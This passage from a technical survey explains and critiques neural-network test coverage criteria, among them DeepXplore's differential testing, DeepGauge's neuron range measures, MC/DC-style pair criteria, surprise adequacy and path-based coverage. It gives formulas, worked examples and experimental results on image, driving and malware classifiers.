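$F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the activation of the chosen neuron. The sum favors inputs that the other networks still assign to $c$, and the next term favors inputs that network $j$ does not. A larger $\lambda_1$ puts more weight on changing network $j$'s prediction relative to preserving the others', and a larger $\lambda_2$ puts more weight on activating new neurons relative to producing disagreements.

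The step size $s$ also affects how long the search takes, because small steps make slow progress and large ones can overshoot. On ImageNet, DeepXplore took 9.3 seconds to find its first disagreement with $s = 0.01$, 1.06 seconds with $s = 10$ and 6.66 seconds with $s = 100$.

DeepXplore's objective combines class probabilities and neuron outputs, whereas FGSM and PGD increase a loss that they can compute only with a correct label. In place of the label, DeepXplore uses the class $c$ on which the networks agree. For network $j$ alone this makes little difference, because lowering the probability $p$ of class $c$ and raising the loss $-\ln p$ require the same direction of change. The search direction differs because the objective also includes the other networks and the chosen neuron.

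For example, let network A be the four-feature classifier from the previous section, with weights $(2, -1, 0.5, 0.1)$ and constant $-0.5$. Let network B have weights $(1, 1, 0.5, 0.1)$ and constant $-0.3$. For the seed $(0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9)$, both have a logit of 0.79 and give class 1 a probability of 0.688. If DeepXplore picks A as the network to change, with $\lambda_1 = 1$ and no coverage term, the gradient is

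$$0.2147 \times \big[(1, 1, 0.5, 0.1) - (2, -1, 0.5, 0.1)\big] \approx (-0.215,\; 0.429,\; 0,\; 0)$$

Features 3 and 4 cancel out because they affect both networks equally. DeepXplore mostly changes feature 2, which pushes the two networks in opposite directions, whereas the loss gradient of A would change feature 1 the most. A step of size 1 gives $(0.385, 0.629, 0.4, 0.9)$. The logit of A falls to −0.07 and that of B rises to 1.00, so A now predicts class 0 while B still predicts class 1.

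To see the effect of the coverage term, suppose one network also has a hidden neuron with activation $x_4 - 0.45$ that barely affects the answer. The neuron outputs 0.45 on the seed, just below a threshold of 0.5. With $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, the coverage term adds 0.1 to the gradient for feature 4, and the step raises that feature from 0.9 to 1.0. The neuron then outputs 0.55 and counts as activated, and the networks still disagree.

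The coverage term can activate a neuron only if the neuron has a nonzero gradient. Pei and colleagues used a threshold of 0 in their main experiments, and a ReLU neuron that is inactive at this threshold has a gradient of zero, so the coverage term has no effect on the step. The neuron will activate only if the other terms happen to move the input far enough. This must have limited the coverage term considerably, since DeepXplore's experiments used the LeNet family, VGG-19 and ResNet50, all of which *DeepGauge* lists as ReLU networks.

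### Constraints on the changes

Because the networks check one another, DeepXplore can make changes that are plainly visible, provided the result is still a realistic input. The program ensures this by editing the gradient before each step. Pei and colleagues wrote three such rules for images:

- To imitate a change in lighting, all pixels become brighter or darker by the same amount. The average of the gradient over the image determines which.
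- To imitate an object in front of the camera, only the pixels inside one small rectangle may change. DeepXplore can place the rectangle anywhere.
- To imitate dirt on the lens, several tiny square patches may become darker but not brighter.

The lighting rule reduces the 784 components of an MNIST image's input gradient to a choice between brighter and darker. An image with whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255 has at most 510 uniformly brighter or darker versions, so a tester could try them all. Pei and colleagues used the other two rules for their example images, but they used only lighting in all other image experiments. Those experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well the gradient would guide a search among more complicated changes.

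In a later version of the paper for *Communications of the ACM*, Pei and colleagues mention that they had since checked every possible result of certain transformations. Unlike a gradient search, such a check can prove that those transformations cause no errors in a network.

For malware, the rules have to keep the file working. The Android classifiers take 545,333 yes-or-no features of an app as input. DeepXplore may change only the features from the manifest, where an app declares its permissions and components. It may add entries but never remove any, so it discards every negative component of the gradient. In one case, adding entries that included a Bluetooth feature caused a classifier to classify a malicious app as harmless. For PDF files, Pei and colleagues adopted restrictions that Šrndić and Laskov had worked out for each feature.

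Many realistic changes do not fit this scheme. Pei and colleagues give rain and snow as examples, because it is hard to compute a gradient that turns a clear road into a snowy one. They also told Foretellix that they had tried starting from random inputs instead of real images. DeepXplore still found disagreements, but the generated inputs did not look realistic.

### Fifteen networks, five datasets

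Pei and colleagues tested three networks for each of five datasets and ran DeepXplore on 2,000 randomly chosen seed inputs for each network. They call an input on which the networks disagree "difference-inducing".

| Dataset | Networks | Differences found |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| ImageNet photographs | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
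| Udacity driving images | three variants of Nvidia's DAVE-2 | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
| PDF files | 2, 3 and 4 hidden layers | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
| Android apps | three malware detectors | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

In total, DeepXplore found 24,470 differences from 30,000 seeds. It took about a second per difference on a laptop. One of the driving networks correctly steered left for a road image but steered right, into the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker.

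Disagreements between networks that score well on their test sets are very easy to find. The number of disagreements is a poor guide to which network is better. LeNet-4 had almost twice as many as LeNet-1, although it was slightly more accurate (98.59% against 98.33%). The number also does not show how many distinct faults caused the disagreements.

Pei and colleagues compared coverage using a number of generated inputs equal to 1% of each test set. DeepXplore's inputs covered on average 34.4% more neurons than the same number of random test inputs and 33.2% more than the same number of adversarial inputs. All three methods covered fewer neurons as the activation threshold rose. DeepXplore's lead is expected, since it was the only method designed to activate new neurons. The comparison shows that the search can raise coverage, but it does not show that higher coverage is useful.

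Pei and colleagues then labeled 100 of the generated inputs by a majority vote of the networks, added them to the 60,000 MNIST training images, and retrained the three LeNets for five passes through the data. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than it did with 100 random or adversarial inputs. This figure is hard to interpret because the LeNets in their main experiments already scored above 98%, so none of them could have gained three percentage points on the ordinary test set. Either the retrained networks started from a lower accuracy, or the random and adversarial inputs made them worse.

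Another experiment used DeepXplore to find mislabelled training data. Pei and colleagues trained one LeNet-5 on correct MNIST labels and another on a copy in which 30% of the 9s were labelled 1. They generated inputs that the first network read as 9 and the second as 1, then looked for the training images most similar to these inputs. The search identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images. However, a developer who suspects the training data are corrupt will rarely have a second network trained on a clean copy.

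### Evidence for the coverage term

With $\lambda_2$ set to 0, DeepXplore could search for disagreements without measuring coverage. Pei and colleagues compared this setting with $\lambda_2 = 1$ in three experiments, each with 2,000 MNIST seeds and a threshold of 0.25.

| Experiment | Neuron coverage, without → with the term | Average "diversity" | Differences found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 237.9 → 283.3 | 871 → 776 |
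| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 194.6 → 253.2 | 789 → 680 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 170.8 → 182.7 | 734 → 658 |

The coverage term raised coverage by just over one percentage point and diversity by 7 to 30%, but it reduced the number of differences by 10 to 14%. Pei and colleagues consider this worthwhile, arguing that DeepXplore finds more differences with the same root cause without the term, and that small gains in coverage can bring large gains in diversity.

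DeepXplore measured diversity by adding up the absolute changes to all the pixels of a generated image, which gives its distance from its own seed, and averaging this over the images. This does not compare the generated images with one another, so a hundred identical images far from their seed would score higher than a hundred different ones close to theirs. Since this experiment presumably used the lighting rule, like the paper's other image experiments, the distance mostly reflects how much brighter or darker the images became. The higher scores may only mean that the coverage term made DeepXplore change the brightness more.

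The paper also doesn't include a count of root causes, so its explanation for the lower number of differences is untested. Coverage-guided tests may have exposed more distinct faults, or they may only have exposed fewer failures. The results also vary a lot between experiments. Diversity was higher without the coverage term in experiment 1 (237.9) than with it in experiment 3 (182.7). All three experiments found a difference in the same direction, but three is a small number. The later version of the paper omits this comparison.

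The running times give no reason to use a large coverage weight either. Pei and colleagues measured how long DeepXplore took to find its first difference with $\lambda_2$ set to 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. The time rose with each increase in $\lambda_2$ on all five datasets, for example from 0.09 to 0.25 seconds for PDF files. They call 0.5 the best value, but it was the smallest they tried in that comparison.

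DeepXplore also argues for neuron coverage by comparing the neurons that different images activate. In its experiment, LeNet-5, which has 268 neurons, processed 100 pairs of images of the same digit and 100 pairs of images of different digits. Each image activated about 84 neurons. On average, two images of the same digit shared 74.2 activated neurons, and two images of different digits shared 45.9. A pair of different digits therefore covered about 121 neurons in total, compared with 94 for a pair of the same digit.

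Coverage responds to image content, at least when the images belong to different classes, but a tester can include every class without measuring coverage. Rare failures often involve an unusual example of a familiar class. Coverage is much less sensitive to differences within a class, because two images of the same digit share 88% of their active neurons.

None of these experiments tests whether a test set with higher coverage finds more faults. *DeepGauge* gave an early sign that it might not. It measured neuron coverage on MNIST and ImageNet at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. The original test images and adversarial versions of them had almost the same coverage at every threshold, although the networks classify most of the original images correctly and fail on the adversarial ones. Independent studies later examined the question in more detail.

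### Full coverage after nine seeds

A coverage measure used to decide when to stop testing should reach its maximum only after thorough testing. Pei and colleagues measured how long DeepXplore needed to reach 100% coverage. They excluded the fully connected layers of the image networks because some neurons there were very hard to activate. The MNIST networks reached full coverage with 9 seeds in about 7 seconds. The ImageNet networks needed 35 seeds, the driving networks 12, the PDF classifiers 6 and the Android classifiers 16, and none took longer than 200 seconds.

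Pei and colleagues present these times as evidence of efficiency, but a measure that reaches 100% this quickly is a poor guide to when to stop testing. Nine seeds cannot include all ten digits, and with 2,000 seeds DeepXplore found between 827 and 1,968 differences in each of these networks. Sekhon and Fleming also found many more errors in LeNet-1 after its coverage had reached 100%. The excluded layers are the last ones in these image networks, where they combine earlier features into a decision, so a tester who stopped at "full" coverage would have ignored them.

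Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, also found that neuron coverage saturates early and called it "too coarse", because a few inputs from the training data could bring it to 100%. According to *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019), they picked 25 MNIST images at random, but where an image left a neuron inactive, they sampled a value for it between 0 and 0.1. The experiment is therefore less clear-cut than Sekhon and Fleming suggest when they cite it for the claim that 25 random inputs achieve nearly full coverage. The two inputs that covered LeNet-1 are better evidence, since they came from running DeepXplore itself.

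A higher threshold makes the target harder to reach, but a tester then cannot tell whether the uncovered neurons represent untested behaviour or never produce large outputs. At 0.75, the complete MNIST test set covers 57.7% of neurons in LeNet-1, 76.4% in LeNet-4 and 83.6% in LeNet-5. The complete PDF test set reaches 100% at the same threshold, so no single setting suits all networks. The tester has to choose both a threshold and a target, and nothing in the paper connects either choice to the number of failures still undiscovered.

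Even a better threshold would not reveal situations that the developers forgot. Foretellix gives the example of a driving network that never saw left-hand traffic in training. The network may have no neurons for it, so tests could activate every neuron without including a car driving on the left. Code coverage has the same weakness, because it cannot reveal that a programmer forgot to write a function. DeepXplore also acknowledges that full neuron coverage does not guarantee that all possible bugs have been found.

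### The need for several networks

DeepXplore needs at least two networks for the same task, and it needs all their weights to compute its gradients. Pei and colleagues say that several networks are easily available for most problems. This is true of public image classifiers, but Foretellix doubts it holds in competitive markets, where a car maker, for instance, would have to test its driving network against its rivals' networks.

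The networks also have to differ enough for DeepXplore to find inputs on which they disagree. Pei and colleagues compared LeNet-1 with slightly altered copies of itself and counted the steps DeepXplore needed to find such an input, averaged over 100 seeds. It took 69.6 steps when the copy had one more filter in each convolutional layer, and 18.7 when it had four more. When the training sets differed by 10,000 images, it took 256.9 steps, and when they differed by 100, it took 616.1. When they differed by only one image, DeepXplore found nothing within 1,000 steps. A developer who tests a new version of a network against the old one may therefore find few differences because the versions are alike, even if both are bad. Comparing it with a very different network will produce many differences, but many of these may be the other network's errors.

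DeepXplore cannot detect errors that all the networks share. When Sekhon and Fleming ran it on MNIST, all the networks gave the same wrong answer to some inputs, and DeepXplore treated those answers as correct. It also reported several correctly handled inputs as errors. This can happen when all the networks misclassify the seed. The class $c$ is then wrong from the start, and if the search moves network $j$ to the right answer, DeepXplore records a difference in which only network $j$ is correct. A majority vote would give this input the wrong label, and retraining on it would teach network $j$ the mistake.

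For some tasks, two networks can disagree without either being wrong. Foretellix points out that a car can often turn either left or right safely, and that two good driving networks may reasonably differ on when it is safe to start a turn. Someone then has to review the differences by hand, which brings back much of the labelling work that DeepXplore was supposed to avoid.

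## Finer measures of what a test set exercises, 2018 to 2022

Neuron coverage saturates early because a neuron counts as covered once any test activates it, so later tests add nothing for that neuron even if they produce different outputs from it. Researchers therefore proposed replacements that divide each neuron's outputs more finely, measure several neurons together, or compare each test with the training data.

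Suppose a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 4 on the training data, and it outputs 0.5, 0.7, 3.2 and 4.6 on four tests. With a threshold of 0, the first test already covers the neuron, so the other three do not change neuron coverage.

### Sections and boundaries of a neuron's range

The criteria in *DeepGauge* start with one pass over the training data, which records the lowest and highest output of every neuron. k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides the range between these two values into $k$ equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach:

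$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T,k) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{S_i^n : \exists\, x \in T,\; \mathrm{out}(n,x) \in S_i^n\}|}{k\,|N|}$$

$S_i^n$ is section $i$ of neuron $n$. With $k = 4$, each section of the example neuron is one unit wide. The outputs 0.5 and 0.7 both fall in the lowest section and 3.2 falls in the highest. The output 4.6 lies outside the range and covers no section, so KMNC is 2/4.

Two more criteria cover the outputs beyond the range. Let $U_T$ be the set of neurons that exceed their training maximum on at least one test, and $L_T$ the set that fall below their training minimum. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) counts both, and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) counts only the upper side:

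$$\mathrm{NBC}(T) = \frac{|U_T| + |L_T|}{2\,|N|} \qquad \mathrm{SNAC}(T) = \frac{|U_T|}{|N|}$$

In the example, the output 4.6 covers the upper side and nothing covers the lower side, so NBC is 1/2 and SNAC is 1/1. If this is a ReLU neuron, its output can never fall below 0, so its NBC can never exceed 1/2. This limit seems to matter in practice. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) measured both criteria on the driving network DAVE-2 with several sets of tests. NBC was half of SNAC every time (6.60% against 13.21% for the largest set), so no test had pushed any neuron's output below its minimum.

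KMNC does not saturate as neuron coverage does, because one test can reach at most one section per neuron, so full coverage with $k = 1{,}000$ takes at least 1,000 tests. At that setting, the 10,000 MNIST test images reached 64.5% to 70.4% of the sections in the three LeNets. With $k = 10{,}000$, they reached 37.2% to 39.7%. But the finest sections are hard to interpret. With 10,000 sections, the example neuron's outputs of 3.2001 and 3.2006 would count as different behaviour, although nothing suggests that the network treats them differently.

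The boundary criteria have the opposite problem, since they treat an output of 4.6 the same as an output of 46. Kim and colleagues object that the criteria ignore how far an activation lies outside the range. Most of the out-of-range outputs in *DeepGauge* were close to the boundary. When *DeepGauge* moved the boundaries outwards by half a standard deviation of each neuron's output, NBC for the MNIST test images on LeNet-4 dropped from 9.1% to 0.7%.

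### The most active neurons in each layer

Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) needs neither training data nor a threshold. It counts the neurons that have been among the $k$ most active in their layer on at least one test:

$$\mathrm{TKNC}(T,k) = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{x \in T}\bigcup_{i} \mathrm{top}_k(x,i)\right|}{|N|}$$

Here $\mathrm{top}_k(x,i)$ is the set of the $k$ most active neurons in layer $i$ on input $x$. If a layer's four neurons output 0, 0.5, 2 and 4, then the last two are covered for $k = 2$. The ranking depends on the other neurons in the layer, so it can't be computed from the example neuron's four outputs alone.

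In a small network, TKNC barely changes as tests are added. On LeNet-1 with $k = 3$, it was 92.3% for the ordinary test images and stayed there after *DeepGauge* added adversarial images of any kind. A related measure counts top-k patterns, the distinct combinations of most active neurons across all the layers, but it can rise with almost every new image. On ImageNet, 5,000 test images produced 4,999 patterns in both VGG-19 and ResNet-50, even with $k = 1$, so a tester learns little more from the count than from the number of images.

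### What a higher score on adversarial inputs means

The main evidence for these criteria comes from adversarial examples. For each LeNet, *DeepGauge* measured the coverage of the 10,000 MNIST test images, then added 10,000 adversarial versions from one attack and measured again. The table gives the LeNet-4 results in percent. The last column uses a version of Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack that limits the change to each pixel.

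| Criterion | Test images alone | With FGSM | With JSMA | With Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMNC, $k = 1{,}000$ | 70.4 | 75.5 | 77.7 | 74.5 |
| KMNC, $k = 10{,}000$ | 39.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 | 50.1 |
| NBC | 9.1 | 12.2 | 16.2 | 10.5 |
| SNAC | 13.5 | 16.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| TKNC, $k = 1$ | 62.2 | 63.5 | 66.2 | 64.9 |

*DeepGauge* concludes that raising these scores could to some extent improve fault detection, while conceding that higher coverage need not reveal new defects.

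The comparison favours the criteria because adding tests to a set can never lower its coverage, and here the number of tests doubled. If a neuron's outputs were spread evenly over 10,000 sections, 10,000 random tests would reach about 63% of them and 20,000 about 86%, even with no adversarial images. A fair comparison would have added 10,000 more ordinary images to a second copy of the test set.

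The Carlini–Wagner images also fit the claim poorly. They cause errors as the others do, but they left SNAC unchanged at 13.5%. On VGG-19, FGSM images raised SNAC from 4.6% to 10.5%, while Carlini–Wagner images raised it only to 4.7%. *DeepGauge* suggests that the smaller changes in Carlini–Wagner images may disturb the network's internal behaviour less. That seems right, and it means the score depends more on the size of the disturbance than on whether the image causes an error.

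Another problem is that the experiment starts with inputs known to cause errors and shows that many produce unusual activations. A tester has to reason in the opposite direction, from a high score to the likelihood that the tests expose errors. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that *DeepGauge* developed no test generator for the criteria and used adversarial attacks to supply the extra inputs. Ordinary images also produce unusual activations. On LeNet-1, the original MNIST test images alone covered 43.3% of the boundary regions.

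In the example, the output of 4.6 might come from a correctly classified digit drawn with a thick pen. That digit would raise NBC and SNAC, while a misclassified digit with an output of 0.6 would raise none of the scores. To show that coverage predicts failures, researchers would have to build many test sets of the same size, without choosing inputs for their errors, and check whether the sets with higher coverage expose more failures or faults. They began to run such studies in 2019.

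### Conditions and decisions between layers

In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2019) looked to aviation for a stricter criterion. They note that modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) came from NASA and that the avionics software standard DO-178C requires it. A decision in a program often combines several conditions, as in their example "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4", and MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

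| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 together make every condition both true and false and produce both outcomes, but all three conditions change between them, so the pair doesn't show which one affected the outcome. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the condition on a, tests 3 and 4 only in the condition on b, and tests 1 and 4 only in the condition on c.

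For a network, Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. A neuron "switches" between two tests if its sum is negative on one and not on the other. Each criterion looks for two tests that produce a particular combination of changes in a pair of neurons:

| Criterion | Neuron in the earlier layer | Neuron in the later layer |
|---|---|---|
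| Sign-sign (SS) | switches, and no other neuron in its layer does | switches |
| Value-sign (VS) | changes in value, and no neuron in its layer switches | switches |
| Sign-value (SV) | switches, and no other neuron in its layer does | changes greatly in value without switching |
| Value-value (VV) | changes in value, and no neuron in its layer switches | changes greatly in value without switching |

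If $O$ is the set of neuron pairs, the coverage for criterion $f$ is

$$M_f(T) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in O : \exists\, x_1, x_2 \in T,\; f(\alpha, x_1, x_2)\}|}{|O|}$$

The tester has to decide what counts as a large change. Sun and colleagues used a factor of 2 for SV and 5 for VV, which they call experimental choices. None of this needs training statistics. Full SS coverage also guarantees full neuron coverage of the later neurons at a threshold of 0, ignoring sums of exactly 0, because a neuron that switches between two tests must be active on one of them.

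The worked example in both papers shows why the analogy with MC/DC is looser than it looks. The network has two inputs, and its first two hidden layers have three neurons each. On the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1), the sums in the first hidden layer are (0.4, 0, −0.1) and (−1, 2, −1). Only the first neuron's sum changes sign, since 0 counts as positive. The first neuron of the next layer weights the three outputs by 2, −7 and 1, so its sum goes from 0.8 to −14 and also changes sign. This pair of neurons therefore counts as SS-covered.

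However, the −14 comes entirely from the second neuron, whose output rose from 0 to 2. If the first neuron alone had switched off, the sum would have been 0 and the later neuron would not have switched. SS coverage keeps the signs of the other neurons fixed but lets their values change, so it doesn't show that the condition had an effect of its own.

There are far more pairs than neurons. The first of the ten MNIST networks that Sun and colleagues tested has 152 hidden neurons in three layers, which form 2,860 pairs between adjacent hidden layers. Fixing which neurons are on or off makes a ReLU network linear, so they could cover a pair by using linear programming to find the closest second input that met the criterion. Each call took 0.49 to 0.94 seconds on a laptop for networks with a few hundred neurons. Keeping only the ten largest weights into each neuron reduced the number of pairs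 and gave similar results. For VGG-16, they switched to a gradient search and covered 2,000 randomly sampled pairs of neuron groups instead of pairs of single neurons.

On the ten small networks, the tests reached 86.7% to 100% SS coverage, and 5.8% to 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial, meaning that two very similar inputs got different labels. For VGG-16 the share was 10.5% to 14.6%, depending on the size of the groups. This is better evidence than results from adding ready-made adversarial images, because the search was designed to meet the criterion and found errors as a by-product. But it also looked for small changes near the decision-making parts of the network, which is how adversarial attacks find errors. The percentages do not separate the benefit of covering new pairs from the benefit of searching close to many seeds.

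### Surprise relative to the training data

Kim and colleagues argue that a test set's diversity is more meaningful when measured against the network's training data. They call the list of activations an input produces its activation trace, $\alpha(x)$, and define the input's surprise by comparing this trace with those of the training inputs. A good test set should then include inputs with many degrees of surprise.

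Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) estimates how densely the training traces are packed around the new one:

$$\mathrm{LSA}(x) = -\log\left(\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x_i \in R} K_H\big(\alpha(x) - \alpha(x_i)\big)\right)$$

$R$ is the set of training inputs or, for a classifier, only those that the network assigns to the same class as $x$. $K_H$ is a bell-shaped function that is large when two traces are close, and its width depends on $H$. A trace in a sparse region has a low density and therefore a high surprise. The estimate becomes unreliable with too many neurons, so Kim and colleagues computed it for one layer at a time and dropped neurons whose activations hardly varied.

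Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) applies only to classifiers. It finds the nearest training trace $\alpha(x_a)$ of the class that the network predicts for $x$, and then the trace $\alpha(x_b)$ of any other class that is nearest to $\alpha(x_a)$:

$$\mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{\lVert \alpha(x) - \alpha(x_a) \rVert}{\lVert \alpha(x_a) - \alpha(x_b) \rVert}$$

Suppose the trace consists only of the example neuron. Its training outputs were 0, 0.6 and 2 for class A and 4 for class B, and the network assigns the first three tests to A and the last to B. The tests with outputs 0.5 and 0.7 are each 0.1 from the nearest class A training output, 0.6, which is 3.4 from the class B output, so their DSA is 0.1/3.4 ≈ 0.03. The DSA is 1.2/2 = 0.6 for the test at 3.2 and 0.6/2 = 0.3 for the one at 4.6. The test at 3.2, in the gap between the classes, is therefore the most surprising, but it does not count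 toward NBC or SNAC because its output lies inside the training range.

Surprise coverage divides the values from 0 to an upper bound $U$ into $n$ equal buckets and reports the share that contain at least one test:

$$\mathrm{SC}(T) = \frac{\left|\left\{i : \exists\, x \in T,\; \mathrm{SA}(x) \in \left(U\tfrac{i-1}{n},\; U\tfrac{i}{n}\right]\right\}\right|}{n}$$

With $U = 1$ and four buckets, the example tests fill three, so distance-based surprise coverage (DSC) is 3/4. The likelihood-based version (LSC) works the same way. The bound is necessary because surprise has no maximum, and a picture of a traffic sign would have high surprise for an animal classifier without being a useful test. The right bound for LSC varies widely. Kim and colleagues set it by hand to 2,000 for MNIST, 100 for Cifar-10, 150 for DAVE-2 and 5 for Chauffeur, another driving network.

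As they added five batches of 1,000 adversarial images to the MNIST test set, LSC rose from 29.5% to 62.0% and DSC from 46.0% to 72.3%, while neuron coverage rose only from 42.7% to 45.5%. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise adversarial images by their DSA, and it achieved an AUC of 97% to 99% on MNIST and 72% to 93% on Cifar-10. The AUC is the chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. The results depended heavily on the choice of layer. LSA from the last hidden layer of the MNIST network reached an AUC of only 38% on Carlini–Wagner images, because they were usually less surprising there than ordinary test images.

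In an experiment that bears more directly on failures, they sorted the original test images by surprise and measured accuracy as they added more surprising ones. Accuracy fell, so surprise has some relation to errors that nobody deliberately caused. In *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023) again report that an input's surprise can reliably predict whether the network handles it correctly. In *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Ju and colleagues (2020) used this relation in an industrial driving project to estimate performance on unlabelled images, and cut labelling costs by up to 50% with negligible inaccuracy.

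These results support measuring the surprise of individual inputs more than they support surprise coverage. If a network fails more often on surprising inputs, a tester looking for failures should run the most surprising ones. Surprise coverage gives as much credit for filling a bucket of unsurprising inputs as for filling a bucket of surprising ones.

Kim and colleagues tried to show by retraining that a wide range of surprise is valuable. They sampled 100 adversarial or synthetic images from the lowest quarter, half or three quarters of the surprise range, or from all of it, and trained the network on them for five more passes. The whole range gave the best result in 13 of 23 configurations. In one of them, accuracy on FGSM images of MNIST was 28.69%, against 15.60% for the lowest quarter. They describe the largest gain as 77.5%, but these two figures give 84%. Each wider range also adds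 more surprising images, so the benefit may come from high surprise rather than variety. Sampling from only the top quarter would have helped to settle this.

### Contributions and decision paths

A neuron with a large output may have little influence on the answer if its outgoing weights are small. *DeepCon*, by Zhou, Dou and colleagues, therefore counts contributions, which are a neuron's output multiplied by the weight of one connection to the next layer. In the paper's example, three neurons output 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, and their weights to the winning class are 0.5, 1.3 and 1, so their contributions are 0.2, 0.26 and 0.3. At a threshold of 0.25, neuron coverage would count the first and third neurons but miss the second, which contributes more than the first.

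The algorithm works backwards from the winning class. It rescales the nonzero contributions to each active neuron so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1, and keeps those above a threshold $t$. The neurons they come from count as active in turn, and the algorithm repeats the step for the layer before. If $C$ is the set of all connections, contribution coverage is

$$\mathrm{ConC}(T) = \frac{|\{c \in C : \exists\, x \in T,\; c \text{ is activated by } x\}|}{|C|}$$

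In the example, the rescaled contributions are 0, 0.6 and 1, so two count. Four more count in the previous layer, for a total of 6 out of 15, or 40%. The measure needs no training data, and Zhou and colleagues estimate that computing the contributions takes about as much computation as one ordinary prediction per test.

The rescaling brings back a weakness of DeepXplore, because the largest contribution to a neuron always becomes 1, however small it was. The most negative contribution always becomes 0 and never counts, even though a strongly negative contribution can decide the network's answer by lowering the score of a rival class or of the winning class.

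In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, coverage kept growing as they added tests, and it did not reach 100% on the full test sets of any of their five networks. They also wrote a generator that follows the gradient towards unused contributions, and 62.6% of its tests made the network err. That rate is high, but it is unclear whether using the new contributions caused the errors or the changes made to reach them would have done so anyway. Their remaining evidence again comes from detecting adversarial examples, for which they report an AUC 13% higher than that of existing criteria.

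In *NPC*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) try to reconstruct the route by which a network reaches its answer. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score of the predicted class among the neurons of each layer, so that the shares in every layer add up to the score. The critical decision path consists of the most relevant neurons in each layer, just enough to account for more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the score. For example, if the score is 10, the relevances in a layer are 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5, and $\alpha$ is 0.7, the path includes the first two neurons, whose relevances add up to 8.

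They extract a path for every training input, group the paths of each predicted class into clusters, and merge each cluster into one typical path. A new test is then compared with every typical path of its predicted class. Structure-based neuron path coverage (SNPC) measures the overlap in each layer as

$$J = \frac{|s \cap \hat{s}|}{|s \cup \hat{s}|}$$

where $s$ is the set of critical neurons for the test and $\hat{s}$ the set on the typical path. If they are {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}, the overlap is 2/4. SNPC sorts the overlaps into $m$ buckets, as surprise coverage does, and divides the number of filled buckets by $n \cdot k \cdot l \cdot m$, for $n$ classes, $k$ clusters per class and $l$ layers. The activation-based version (ANPC) uses the same denominator. For each cluster, it finds the training input whose path is most like the test's and sorts the distance between their activations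 along the typical path into buckets.

Small test sets score low because the denominator is large. On MNIST, with 10 classes, 4 clusters per class and 200 buckets per cluster, each layer has 8,000 buckets. One test can fill at most 4 of them, so 1,000 tests can cover at most 50%.

Xie and colleagues first tested whether the neurons on an input's path affect the network's prediction. Setting those neurons to zero changed 95.8% to 100% of the predictions in their five networks. Setting all the other neurons to zero changed at most 2.1% in four of the networks and 12.5% in the fifth. This is good evidence that the networks rely on the neurons in these paths. There was no such evidence for the neurons counted by earlier criteria.

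They also improved on the adversarial experiment by keeping the number of tests fixed. They started with 1,000 correctly classified images and replaced 1% to 10% of them with misclassified test images or adversarial ones. SNPC and ANPC generally rose with the number of errors, more steadily than the other criteria did. Neuron coverage and KMNC also rose with misclassified test images, but KMNC fell on three networks as adversarial images replaced ordinary ones. The experiment in *DeepGauge* could not have shown such a fall because it only added images.

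The plots divide each change in coverage by the range of changes for that criterion, so a rise of a hundredth of a point can look as large as a rise of ten points. The design also still starts with known errors. In a separate test, the average correlation between SNPC and how evenly the generated inputs were spread over the predicted classes was 0.87 for sets of 500 inputs and 0.61 for sets of 100. But a tester can count the predicted classes directly, without extracting any paths.

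### The cost of measuring

Xie and colleagues timed the criteria on sets of 1,000 tests. The table gives the times in seconds for three of their networks, excluding the initial processing of the training data. Their neuron coverage figures use a threshold of 0.

| Criterion | Five-layer network, MNIST | VGG-16, Cifar-10 | VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 0.67 | 2.17 | 30.45 |
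| NBC | 1.92 | 28.75 | 88.02 |
| KMNC | 3.50 | 54.67 | 146.43 |
| LSC | 26.25 | 21.00 | 154.27 |
| DSC | 59.75 | 73.00 | 173.27 |
| SNPC | 8.83 | 91.17 | 119.75 |
| ANPC | 10.25 | 135.50 | 203.24 |

These times are tolerable for grading a finished test set, but they add up when a generator has to measure coverage after every change. Surprise is slow to compute because each test's trace must be compared with many training traces. Weiss and colleagues (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, described the number of distance calculations as quadratic and released an equivalent program that cut the time by up to 97%. For ImageNet, Kim and colleagues later compared tests with only a sample of the training data.

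These criteria also require initial processing of the training data. KMNC, NBC and SNAC need only two stored numbers per neuron, but surprise coverage needs the training traces, and path coverage needs a relevance calculation for every training input. Retraining changes the activations, so the tester has to repeat this work for each new version of the network.

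## Test generators steered by coverage, 2018 to 2026

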